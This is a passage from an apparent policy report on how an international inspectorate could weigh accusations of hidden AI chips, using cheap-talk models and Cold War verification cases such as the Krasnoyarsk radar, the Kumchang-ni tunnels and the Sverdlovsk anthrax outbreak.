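*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) sets out a simple version of this problem, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a site may hold anything from zero to 100,000 H100-equivalents, with every value equally likely. The inspectorate wants its response to match the true number, and the accuser wants a response that would suit a number 10,000 higher. If the inspectorate believed exact figures, an accuser that knew of 20,000 would report 30,000. The inspectorate would learn to discount the accuser's figures, and the accuser would exaggerate further.

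The inspectorate can still believe two vaguer statements, "fewer than 30,000" and "more than 30,000". It would respond as if the number were 15,000 or 65,000, the middle of each range. If the site held exactly 30,000, the accuser would want a response suited to 40,000. That is halfway between 15,000 and 65,000, so the accuser would have no preference between the statements. If the site held fewer, the accuser would prefer the lower statement, and if it held more, the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

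If the accuser's bias is *b*, the boundary between the two statements falls at 50,000 − 2*b*. A bias of 5,000 allows three ranges, with boundaries at about 13,000 and 47,000. The boundary between two statements reaches zero at a bias of 25,000, and at that bias or above the inspectorate learns nothing from the accuser's statements.

An inspectorate should therefore read a precise but unsupported figure as a rough range, and should not treat vagueness as a sign of dishonesty. It should ignore an unsupported accusation from a state that wants a visit whether or not there is anything to find. Such a state would make the accusation equally often in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the posterior would equal the prior.

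The model is a worst case for the inspectorate, because nobody can ever inspect the site and the sender speaks only once. It also assumes that the sender knows the truth exactly, which most real accusers do not. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

### Evidence that the inspectorate can check

Other models assume that senders can hide information but cannot lie about it, because the receiver can check whatever they show. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, this approach and cheap talk account for most theoretical work on direct communication.

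Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may be able to learn everything relevant from one party with a stake in the result, if the decision maker reasons well about motives and knows both what the party wants and which facts matter. This decision maker treats missing evidence as unfavorable to the party. If an accuser with access to an invoice does not show it, the decision maker infers that the invoice would weaken the charge, so an accuser whose invoice supports the charge will show it.

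This reasoning works poorly for intelligence. Washington might withhold an intercept because it contradicts the tip or because it would reveal a source, and the inspectorate could not tell which. Often the inspectorate would not know that the intercept existed.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally solve the problem for a poorly informed decision maker. It can if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. The interests of the United States and China are that opposed. If the United States showed the inspectorate an invoice for 2,500 servers but left out a later one for their resale, China would have a strong reason to supply the missing invoice.

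An innocent state may be unable to prove its innocence, however. The owner of a cold-storage warehouse can produce maintenance records for its freezers, but these don't prove there are no chips in the basement. Evidence can also be forged, as the Niger documents were. The inspectorate could make missing evidence more informative by publishing, before any dispute, the documents it expects with a tip and with a reply, so that a state that left one out would have to explain why.

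### Asking a second state

Krishna and Morgan studied whether a decision maker does better by consulting two biased experts. Both experts know the truth, and everybody knows how biased they are. The first gives advice publicly, the second hears it and responds, and then the decision maker acts.

If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker can learn no more from both than from the less biased one alone. So if the United States and Britain both wanted China's hidden computing to look large, Britain's endorsement of an American charge would add nothing, even if Britain had its own intelligence. A British photograph could help, because the inspectorate could examine it and Britain might know something the United States did not, but the model leaves out both possibilities.

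When the experts have opposite biases, consulting both always helps, provided at least one of them is not an extremist. Sometimes two experts who would each reveal nothing alone together reveal the exact truth over part of the range. If both are extremists, the decision maker learns nothing. The benefit also disappears when an extremist speaks last.

That is awkward for an inspectorate, since fairness suggests giving the accused the last word, and the accused would deny the charge whether or not it was true. The inspectorate should still hear the denial, but it will usually learn only from evidence that comes with it. For a second opinion, it would do better to ask a state with less at stake in the result.

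Krishna and Morgan note that a decision maker consulting two experts would surely benefit if neither knew that the other was advising. The inspectorate could get close to this by asking several governments what they knew about ten buildings, only one of which appeared in the tip.

These results assume a dispute over a single quantity. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when there are several questions and more than one sender, a receiver can generally learn the whole truth, however extreme the senders' interests. The receiver believes each sender only on matters where that sender's interests agree with its own. If Washington cares only how many chips the inspectorate thinks China holds, and a third state cares only which firm is blamed for shipping them, the inspectorate could believe the third state about the number and Washington about the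 firm.

Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the example of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented a great deal of information on health and the environment but almost ignored the economy, while their opponents argued almost entirely about jobs. The House learned a good deal from both lobbies, although neither lobby's goals quite matched the House's.

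The method requires the senders' interests to point in different directions, but not exactly opposite ones. When one state accuses another, their interests are nearly opposite. For example, Washington wants a finding against China and Beijing wants none.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, proved that no equilibrium reveals the whole truth when the possible answers are bounded and the advisers' biases are large and not in similar directions. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants too much for education and another wants too much for the military. The policymaker can set education spending from the second analyst's report and military spending from the first's, since neither has a reason to distort that part. But spending cannot fall below zero, so a false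 report and an honest one may together call for more than the whole budget, and the policymaker then cannot tell who exaggerated.

The possible answers to an inspectorate's questions are bounded too. A site cannot hold fewer than zero chips or more than have been made, and inspectors have a limited number of days a year to divide among countries. The optimistic result is therefore least likely to hold in the most important disputes, where both governments have a great deal at stake.

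The inspectorate would also be unsure how biased each government was. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) shows that one expert can be better than two if the decision maker is worried enough about advice from extremists. Thordal-Le Quement examines a receiver who consults experts one at a time, at some cost, without knowing which are biased. A biased expert may imitate an honest one to discourage the receiver from asking anyone else, so the receiver can be worse off when more experts are available.

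The inspectorate could also ask its own analysts for a second opinion. Their aims are closer to its own than a rival state's are, but they often know less. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader with a similar choice. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may at first do better to stop consulting the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. In models of this kind, a biased adviser tells the truth when a lie would push the decision further than even that adviser wants. A second adviser reduces the effect of each message, so a lie is less likely to push the decision too far.

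This is a reason to ask the accuser for its full account before telling it what the analysts think. It is a poor reason to do without analysts, because the advisers in these models only talk, while an inspectorate's analysts would examine photographs and sales records and so be more likely to detect a lie.

### When a visit reveals that somebody reported

The accuser might be a Malaysian shipping firm or a Dutch engineer, rather than a great power, who knows about the warehouse and fears what the accused would do in return. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, studies this problem. A principal wants to use a monitor's reports, which nobody can verify, to decide when to act against an agent who may be misbehaving. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal acts.

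If inspectors visit only after a report, the agent can threaten to punish the shipping firm for any visit and never have to do it, because the firm keeps quiet and nobody visits. If inspectors also visit some warehouses by lottery, the agent will sometimes face a visit although the firm said nothing. It must then either punish a firm that obeyed, at a loss to itself, or let everyone see that the threat was empty.

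Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too strongly to reports will stop receiving them. The response has to be partly random, with some visits made without a report and some reports leading to no visit. If inspectors made 20 visits a year by lottery and five because of tips, a visited operator who knew only those totals would put the chance that somebody had reported it at one in five.

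The inspection lottery would have to include undeclared buildings. If inspectors visited only declared data centers at random, an inspection of a refrigerated warehouse would reveal that someone had tipped them off. The inspectorate would need the right to enter ordinary buildings that could hide computing, such as cold stores with a steady load of 10 megawatts or more, and their owners would object. Ignoring some reports would also be risky under a low limit on training compute, because a forbidden run might take only days.

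The model fits small states and individuals better than it fits Washington, which has less to fear from retaliation but may worry about exposing a source. It also assumes that the principal can commit to a policy. A council of governments would find it hard to defend a visit ordered by lottery, and even harder to defend ignoring a tip that turned out to be true.

Protecting accusers in this way makes it harder to deter liars, because an accuser whose name stays secret loses no public credibility when its charge proves false. The inspectorate could still keep a private record of each source's accuracy and give less weight to sources with a poor record, but this would not deter a firm that expected to report only once.

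Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can use unverifiable reports to judge whether a policy works, but only if it allows for how the policy affects reporting. If tips about Malaysian warehouses stopped after the inspectorate announced a new penalty, smuggling might have fallen or informants might have become more afraid.

### A tip as a way into a rival's site

A visit can reveal far more than whether a building contains undeclared chips. Coe and Vaynman built a model of arms control around this problem, in which one state may arm in secret while another watches it. The watched state can stay closed, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence, or open itself to inspection. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but what it reveals may also give the watching state an advantage in a war or an arms race.

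An inspection deal works only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors had to catch 70% of violations to deter cheating, but access that caught more than 50% would expose too much. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict, both sides would always accept some level of inspection, however strong the temptation to cheat.

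They find the same conflict in three periods of history. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government, although by 1996 it had no active weapons program to hide.

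An accused state's refusal to allow a visit is weak evidence of guilt, because innocent states with secrets to protect may refuse too. If guilty states refused 90% of visits and these innocent states refused half, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would be only 1.8.

Coe and Vaynman's model does not include a lying accuser, because their watching state may miss a violation but never sees one that is not there. Their point about access still affects the deterrence condition, since whatever a visit reveals is part of *g*. If a false charge is worth 1 unit in embarrassment and 4 in what inspectors would see, and *q* is 10%, deterring it takes a loss of more than 50 units. Rules that hid three-quarters of the secrets from inspectors would lower that threshold to 20.

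Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskiest where a government conceals a great deal and its military runs the sites. A tip about a military laboratory should therefore count for less than the same tip about a commercial warehouse, because a liar has more to gain from entering the laboratory. Analysts would have to weigh this against the prior, which should be higher for a military site because a state that wanted to hide a cluster might well put it on a military base.

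Daley proposes a design rule called filterability. Inspectors' methods should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also warns that better AI tools may later extract secrets from data that looked harmless when inspectors collected it, so a false tip could benefit the accuser more than the inspectorate assumed.

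### Making a tip costly or checkable

The simplest requirement is that a tip include an address, a date and an approximate number of chips. An honest accuser who knows of a real site loses little by giving these details, but a liar has to make claims that inspectors could disprove by visiting.

The accuser could also deposit its full evidence, under seal, with a small panel that both sides approve. The panel would open it only if inspectors found nothing. In the earlier example, inspectors who refuted a false accuser's charge could show that it had lied in only a quarter of cases. If sealed evidence raised that to three-quarters, *q* would rise from 10% to 30%, and a loss of a little over three times the gain would be enough to deter lying. An agency with a vulnerable source might still refuse to deposit anything.

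If challenge inspections were limited to three a year, for example, a false charge would use up a third of the accuser's chances to investigate a real site. That would deter a state that expects to need its inspections, but not one that only wants to embarrass its rival.

Reciprocal access would reduce what a state gains from a false accusation. If inspectors found nothing, the accused could choose a comparable site in the accuser's territory for a visit, so the accuser would reveal about as much as it had learned. But this would penalize mistaken accusers as much as liars, and a violator that cleared its building in time would gain a visit to its rival's site.

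Fines are the weakest of these measures. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its executive council to consider whether a state that abuses the right to a challenge inspection should help pay for it, but the amount would be trivial for a great power. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies messages that combine costless statements with a part that is costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks toward zero, the model becomes indistinguishable from ordinary cheap talk.

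### Whether anyone can estimate the numbers

An obvious objection is that nobody can measure a real government's incentives so finely. Many of the models assume that everybody knows how biased each sender is, but officials within the American and Chinese governments disagree among themselves about what they want. A government also does not weigh *g* against *r* as one person would. A minister may gain from a false charge this year and leave office before anyone exposes it, so the loss falls on a successor.

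The estimates are also too uncertain to give a useful single answer. If the prior is between 1% and 10%, the true-report rate between 30% and 80%, and the false-report rate between 2% and 20%, the posterior could be anywhere from 1.5% to 82%. An analyst could defend almost any conclusion by choosing numbers from those ranges. Daley makes a similar point about the 1963 test-ban talks, where the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than technical results.

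An inspectorate can often avoid estimating the false-report rate by asking how low it would have to be to justify a particular step. With a prior of 5% and a true-report rate of 60%, a tip makes a violation more likely than not only if the accuser would accuse an innocent state less than about 3% of the time. Few analysts could defend so low a rate for a rival power, so an unsupported tip should almost never lead to a finding.

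The inspectorate needs less certainty to visit a site than to declare a breach. If it was willing to visit any site with at least a 10% chance of a violation, the same tip would justify a visit as long as the false-report rate was below about 28%. Analysts who put that rate at 5% and analysts who put it at 25% would therefore both send inspectors without declaring a breach.

This works less well when they disagree about the accused. If the prior probability of cheating is 1% instead of 5%, the false-report rate has to be below about 5% to justify the visit. Two governments that seem to be arguing about an accuser's honesty may be arguing about how likely they thought cheating was before the tip arrived.

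## Testing a charge about a visible site, from the Krasnoyarsk radar to Kumchang-ni

Two past American accusations resemble a tip about a suspected data center. In both, satellites had photographed a large structure, the accused government admitted it existed, and the dispute was about its purpose. In 1983 the United States correctly accused the Soviet Union of building a forbidden radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. In 1998 it suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ni, but its inspectors found empty tunnels.

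### The rule and its exception

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. A government with a nationwide defense might think it could attack first and block the retaliation. The treaty also restricted radars because they take years to build, while interceptor missiles can be added fairly quickly. A radar built to warn of an attack could also help guide interceptors if it stood deep inside the country. Article VI(b) therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

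A satellite can check both of those conditions. But Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the negotiators also agreed on an exception for large radars that track objects in space, which could stand anywhere. Because one radar can both track objects in space and give early warning of missiles, a satellite image cannot show which purpose it is meant to serve.

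### What the photographs showed

According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), American analysts identified the radar in July 1983. It had two buildings 840 meters apart, a transmitter and a receiver, and the receiver would be about 86 meters high when finished. By comparing the site with similar radars, the analysts estimated that construction had started two to two and a half years earlier. Even a building that size went unnoticed for that long, partly because of cloud and the long northern nights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

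The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, the one direction in which Soviet early-warning coverage had a gap. Its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas older Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites used four different tilts to cover the whole sky.

*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the first confrontation, based on a secret American report that Gertz had obtained. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building the radar. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft. Ellis answered that the radar could not observe those spacecraft entering orbit or landing because of its location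 and orientation.

A third possibility was that the radar would direct interceptors against incoming warheads. The table compares what Americans could observe with what an analyst would expect to see under each explanation.

| Observation | Tracking spacecraft | Early warning | Battle management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the one gap in Soviet warning coverage | A coincidence | Expected | Possible |
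| Same design and tilt as known early-warning radars | Possible, since such radars can also track satellites | Expected | Less likely, since the radars with this job near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees |
| Stands 760 kilometers inland | Allowed | Odd, because it loses about six minutes of warning | Expected |
| No protection against a nuclear blast and no interceptors nearby | Expected | Expected | Unlikely, unless the Soviet Union planned to add them later |

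Early warning is the purpose that fits the Krasnoyarsk radar best, but its location gave up six minutes of warning, a serious loss out of about 22 for a missile launched from a submarine. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985) reports how some American analysts explained the choice of site. In their account, the Soviet Union had been unable to maintain two earlier stations in the northern tundra, so it built this one near the Trans-Siberian Railway and hoped to pass it off as a space tracker.

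### Disagreement among Western analysts

Gelb reports that British officials asked Washington for its data and produced a preliminary assessment in January 1985. They called battle management "unlikely" and the space-tracking explanation "plausible". Some American experts agreed, noting that the American early-warning system Pave Paws also tracked objects in space. Even these doubters thought early warning was the most likely purpose.

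The British assessment used American data, so it gave a second opinion on the reasoning but did not corroborate the photographs. The photographs needed little corroboration, because Moscow never denied where the radar stood or which way it faced.

Senior American officials claimed more than the photographs supported. Ellis had argued in 1983 that the radar filled a gap in early-warning coverage, but by 1985 many officials were saying it was more probably a step toward a nationwide missile defense. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the CIA thought the site might be quite vulnerable to attack, and a radar that an enemy could easily destroy is a poor choice for managing a battle. The larger charge was also unnecessary, because an inland early-warning radar was already a breach.

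Washington had a motive to exaggerate. Critics quoted by Gertz said the Reagan administration was complaining about violations in order to loosen the treaty and make room for its planned space-based missile defense. An inspectorate would be right to discount claims from an accuser that wanted to escape its obligations, but here it should have discounted only the claims that depended on Washington's judgment, since anyone with a map could check the radar's distance from the border.

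### The countercharges about Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow replied that the United States was breaking the same article by replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with modern ones. Washington answered that both stations had existed in 1972 and that the article covered only radars deployed "in the future". The Soviet argument had some force, since neither station stood on the edge of American territory and the new Fylingdales radar would look in every direction. For a time Moscow offered to give up Krasnoyarsk only if the United States dismantled both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

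The dispute was about how to read the text, so photographs could not have settled it. It also had no bearing on whether Krasnoyarsk was a breach. An inspectorate that received a charge and a countercharge together would have to avoid treating them as a bargain in which the two alleged violations cancel out.

The roles reversed about a decade later. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reports that Russian generals accused an American-linked radar at Vardø in Norway of serving missile defense, while American and Norwegian officials insisted it only tracked space debris.

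### The visit of 1987

In September 1987 Soviet officials let three Democratic congressmen, staff and two outside scientists into the Krasnoyarsk radar site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), the group stayed four hours, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found the radar shoddily built and at least two years from completion. Its walls had not been reinforced against a nuclear blast, so they thought it was unlikely ever to be used for missile defense.

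The visitors announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", presumably meaning that an unfinished radar was not yet in use. The treaty's wording gave this reading some support, because Article VI(b) bans early-warning radars that a state deploys, whereas the definition of missile-defense equipment expressly includes items under construction. The State Department said the visit changed nothing and demanded that Moscow dismantle the radar.

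Both sides had a point, because they were answering different questions. The visit provided good evidence that the radar was not for battle management, but almost none on whether it was for early warning, a question that depended on features satellites had already shown. A headline clearing the Soviet Union was therefore wrong, even though the visitors accurately described what they saw.

Soviet officials already knew that the radar broke the treaty. *The Glasnost Tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a December 1986 memo in which Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defense official, acknowledged the violation. It also cites a June 1986 report in which the CIA correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reasons for its location, which were transport and cost. The CIA did not release the report until 2000.

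### Why the Soviet Union admitted it

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar in October 1987. The next month his senior ministers proposed using the radar to win American concessions, and in July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle it if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years.

In July 1988, Powell told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that his advisers disagreed over whether to call the radar a "material breach", which under international law would let the United States suspend parts of the treaty. No agency had proposed suspending anything, and opponents of the declaration warned that making it without acting on it would look weak. Both options in the attached paper included refusing to sign new strategic arms treaties until Moscow resolved the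 violation.

In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which Hoffman calls dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' proposal two years earlier. Nobody had found decisive new evidence about the radar since then. Shevardnadze said that dismantling it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms. The admission therefore had more to do with what Moscow wanted from Washington than with any test of the charge.

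### What the consultative commission did and failed to do

The exchange between Ellis and Starodubov took place in the Standing Consultative Commission, which Article XIII of the treaty set up to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. The commission had an American and a Soviet delegation and met in private.

Private talks had worked before, and they let Moscow give way without admitting anything. In 1975 the United States used them to complain that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defense radar to track ballistic missiles during tests, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

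In the Krasnoyarsk case, the commission's main achievement was getting a specific explanation from the accused within months. Starodubov said which spacecraft the radar would track, so American analysts could calculate whether it could track them. A vague answer, such as "scientific research", would have been hard to refute.

The commission could do no more after that, because each side supplied information only if it chose to, neither had a right to inspect, and no third party could decide who was right. The governments could also neglect it. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played it down between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. Gertz's article illustrates the problem. Officials told him that exchanges in the commission were highly confidential, but he already had a secret account of them.

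So it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the commission's design and how much to the governments. A commission with inspectors might have reached Krasnoyarsk years earlier, but both delegations would still have had to agree to its finding.

### An accuser that was right and wrong in the same speech

In a November 1986 speech, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, made the Krasnoyarsk charge and repeated a Pentagon claim that the Soviet Union had ground-based lasers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, able to attack satellites. Hoffman reports that a Soviet physicist proposed inviting Americans to see the lasers, but the party leadership refused in February 1987 because visitors would discover how old the equipment was.

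American scientists finally visited in July 1989 and found the lasers too weak to harm a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. The same group judged the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation but no threat, because the distance between its two buildings ruled out battle management.

Gates's speech was right about the radar but wrong about the lasers, so one sound charge was not a reason to trust the rest. An analyst who took the refusal to open Sary Shagan as a sign of guilt would also have been wrong, because Moscow was hiding its backwardness.

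### The tunnels at Kumchang-ni

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its plutonium program at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had detected a huge underground complex northwest of Yongbyon that might be a secret replacement for the frozen program.

The evidence was circumstantial. FAS's *Kumchangni* summarises South Korean reports of a guarded, isolated site with a high-voltage fence, an artificial lake and about 400,000 cubic meters of excavation, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. A reactor needs cooling water, power lines and secrecy, but so do other kinds of facility. A South Korean opposition politician predicted that the plant would start in four to six years and soon yield plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, although no outsider had seen a plant there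 or entered the excavation.

In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, doubted the charge. He knew from his visits that the country put many kinds of facility underground. He attributed the charge to deliberate leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to change American policy, and he urged an inspection. His doubts proved justified, but that does not show he was right about the leakers' motives.

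In November 1998, North Korea refused to allow access on acceptable terms. It said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. In March 1999 it dropped the fee, and the United States agreed to a program to help it grow potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* adds that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, also worth about $300 million, after the inspection. Washington insisted that its food aid was humanitarian, but North Korea could reasonably have seen it as payment.

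Fourteen Americans spent May 20 to 22 at the site. According to the official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured every underground area, filmed the tunnels and crossed them repeatedly by a route they chose themselves. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock. The team found no sign of hidden areas or of equipment ever having been installed. The State Department concluded that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to a plant for extracting plutonium.

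The inspectors paid little attention to what North Korea said the tunnels were for. James Rubin, the U.S. State Department's spokesman, told reporters that an inspection was meant to learn the facts at the site.

Some doubt remained because the visit came early. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports Rubin as saying that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect to find nuclear equipment. The bare rock was strong evidence that North Korea had not cleared out a plant before the visit, but much weaker evidence about its future plans, since an unfinished nuclear site might also be bare rock. The State Department accepted that North Korea could convert the tunnels with substantial changes. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team visited in May 2000 and found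 the site unchanged.

Clearing Kumchang-ni did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium-enrichment program, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon.

### The two cases compared

| | Krasnoyarsk | Kumchang-ni |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | Strong, because location and orientation were the breach and matched a known type of radar | Weak, because digging, water and power fit many uses |
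| Time to resolution | Six years and three months from detection to admission | Nine months from the public report to the first visit |
| What settled it | A political decision in Moscow, after the satellites had shown most of what mattered | Measurements inside the site |
| Cost to the accuser | Its exaggerated claim let visitors appear to refute the whole charge | Months of crisis, a potato program, perhaps food aid, and some credibility |

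The charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar was better supported than the one about Kumchang-ni, but it took about eight times as long to resolve. North Korea gained by letting inspectors in because they would find nothing, while the Soviet Union had a real radar to protect and could hope to trade it for concessions. How quickly a dispute ends may be a poor guide to how good the evidence was.

A mistake at Krasnoyarsk would have harmed Washington more, because it was threatening to hold up treaties on strategic arms. At Kumchang-ni it put the Agreed Framework at risk, and in 1998 Congress made funding for the fuel oil conditional on progress over the site. But North Korea never showed that the Americans had lied, so the United States never faced the penalty for a knowingly false charge, which is the loss in the deterrence condition.

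North Korea's demand for $300 million also suggests a danger in letting accused states charge for access. An innocent state can profit from looking guilty, and a poor one might dig more tunnels to attract suspicion. An AI agreement should therefore set the terms of access before any accusation.

### What carries over to a data center

The ABM Treaty's drafters chose conditions that a satellite could check, then added an exception that depended on what a radar was for. The reference agreement has a similar weakness. It requires states to declare large training runs, but a building full of chips may be used to answer customers' questions instead. A limit on unmonitored chips, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would avoid the problem, but an exemption for sites that only serve customers would bring it back.

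The accused should also have to give a specific explanation early, as Starodubov did. The owner of a real cold store can name its customers and say how many tons of food arrive each week, and analysts can compare the answer with the trucks in satellite images.

The Krasnoyarsk radar, however, could not be moved, and its buildings were still standing four years after the satellites found them, so the Americans lost little evidence by waiting. The warehouse's 2,500 servers would weigh about 330 tonnes, at roughly 130 kilograms each, and could be taken away in some 16 truckloads. Ten pairs of technicians, each removing two servers an hour for 16 hours a day, would finish in eight days. Bargaining over access took nine months at Kumchang-ni, far longer than the technicians would need. If the servers were kept running instead, they could perform nearly 5 × 10^26 operations in nine months at full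 rated speed.

The radar also needed years of work in the open, which fitting out an existing warehouse does not.

Inspectors can partly compensate for the removal of equipment by looking for things that take longer to remove. At Kumchang-ni the unfinished rock was more convincing than the absence of equipment. In a warehouse the equivalent would be transformers, heavy cabling and the pipes that carry cooling water to racks. In the earlier example, the operator could nearly always clear out the servers in time, so finding none lowered the probability of a violation only from 61% to 59%. If that operator could also strip out the cabling and pipes in only 10% of cases, finding no trace of either would lower the probability from 61% to about 14%.

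Electricity records could help inspectors decide whether to clear a site they reached late, if the accused state's utility kept honest records. If the warehouse's demand had fallen by 20 megawatts one week before the visit, inspectors would need an explanation.

An unfinished data center would raise the same doubt as the unfinished tunnels. Inspectors who found empty halls with cooling installed could say that no run had taken place there, but they would have to come back because the chips could arrive the following week.

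## Testing a charge about a hidden activity, from Sverdlovsk anthrax to yellow rain

Satellites could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar, and inspectors could measure the tunnels at Kumchang-ni. Two other American accusations, both from the Cold War, concerned events that no outside investigator had seen. In 1980 the United States suggested that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had started in a military laboratory. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made from mold for attacks on villages in Southeast Asia. Moscow denied both charges. In each case some outside scientists thought a natural cause was plausible. They turned out to be wrong about Sverdlovsk and probably right about Southeast Asia.

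Both charges implied a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by inhaling spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. In April and May 1979 an outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, and the State Department raised the matter publicly in March.

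Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak took detailed figures to the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 from eating meat and 17 from skin contact, and 64 deaths, all among people who had eaten the meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recall that four of them attended the American meetings, including Alexander Langmuir, who had founded the US government's training program for epidemic investigators. The four found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of cases.

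They had good reasons. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before 1917, and Soviet journals had described an outbreak among animals south of the city in the spring of 1979. During the epidemic, officials had put up posters warning against uninspected meat and had burned such meat at road checkpoints. The dates also seemed to fit tainted meat better than a single leak. Patients kept falling ill for about six weeks, into the middle of May, while the little human data then available suggested that people who breathed in spores became ill within two to six days.

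In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, so he was well placed to know. But he was repeating what the KGB had told him, he gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt.

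### Mapping the dead against the wind

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking for access for years. His team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families. They also interviewed relatives, read the names on gravestones and used notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled anthrax. The team gathered data on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

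They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Nine of the patients lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but a local leak could still have exposed five of them, who had attended military reserve classes that week at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the men went home every evening, so if they breathed in the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime, on or after that Monday.

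Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces the team knew, 57 spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived in the strip. Beyond the city, sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

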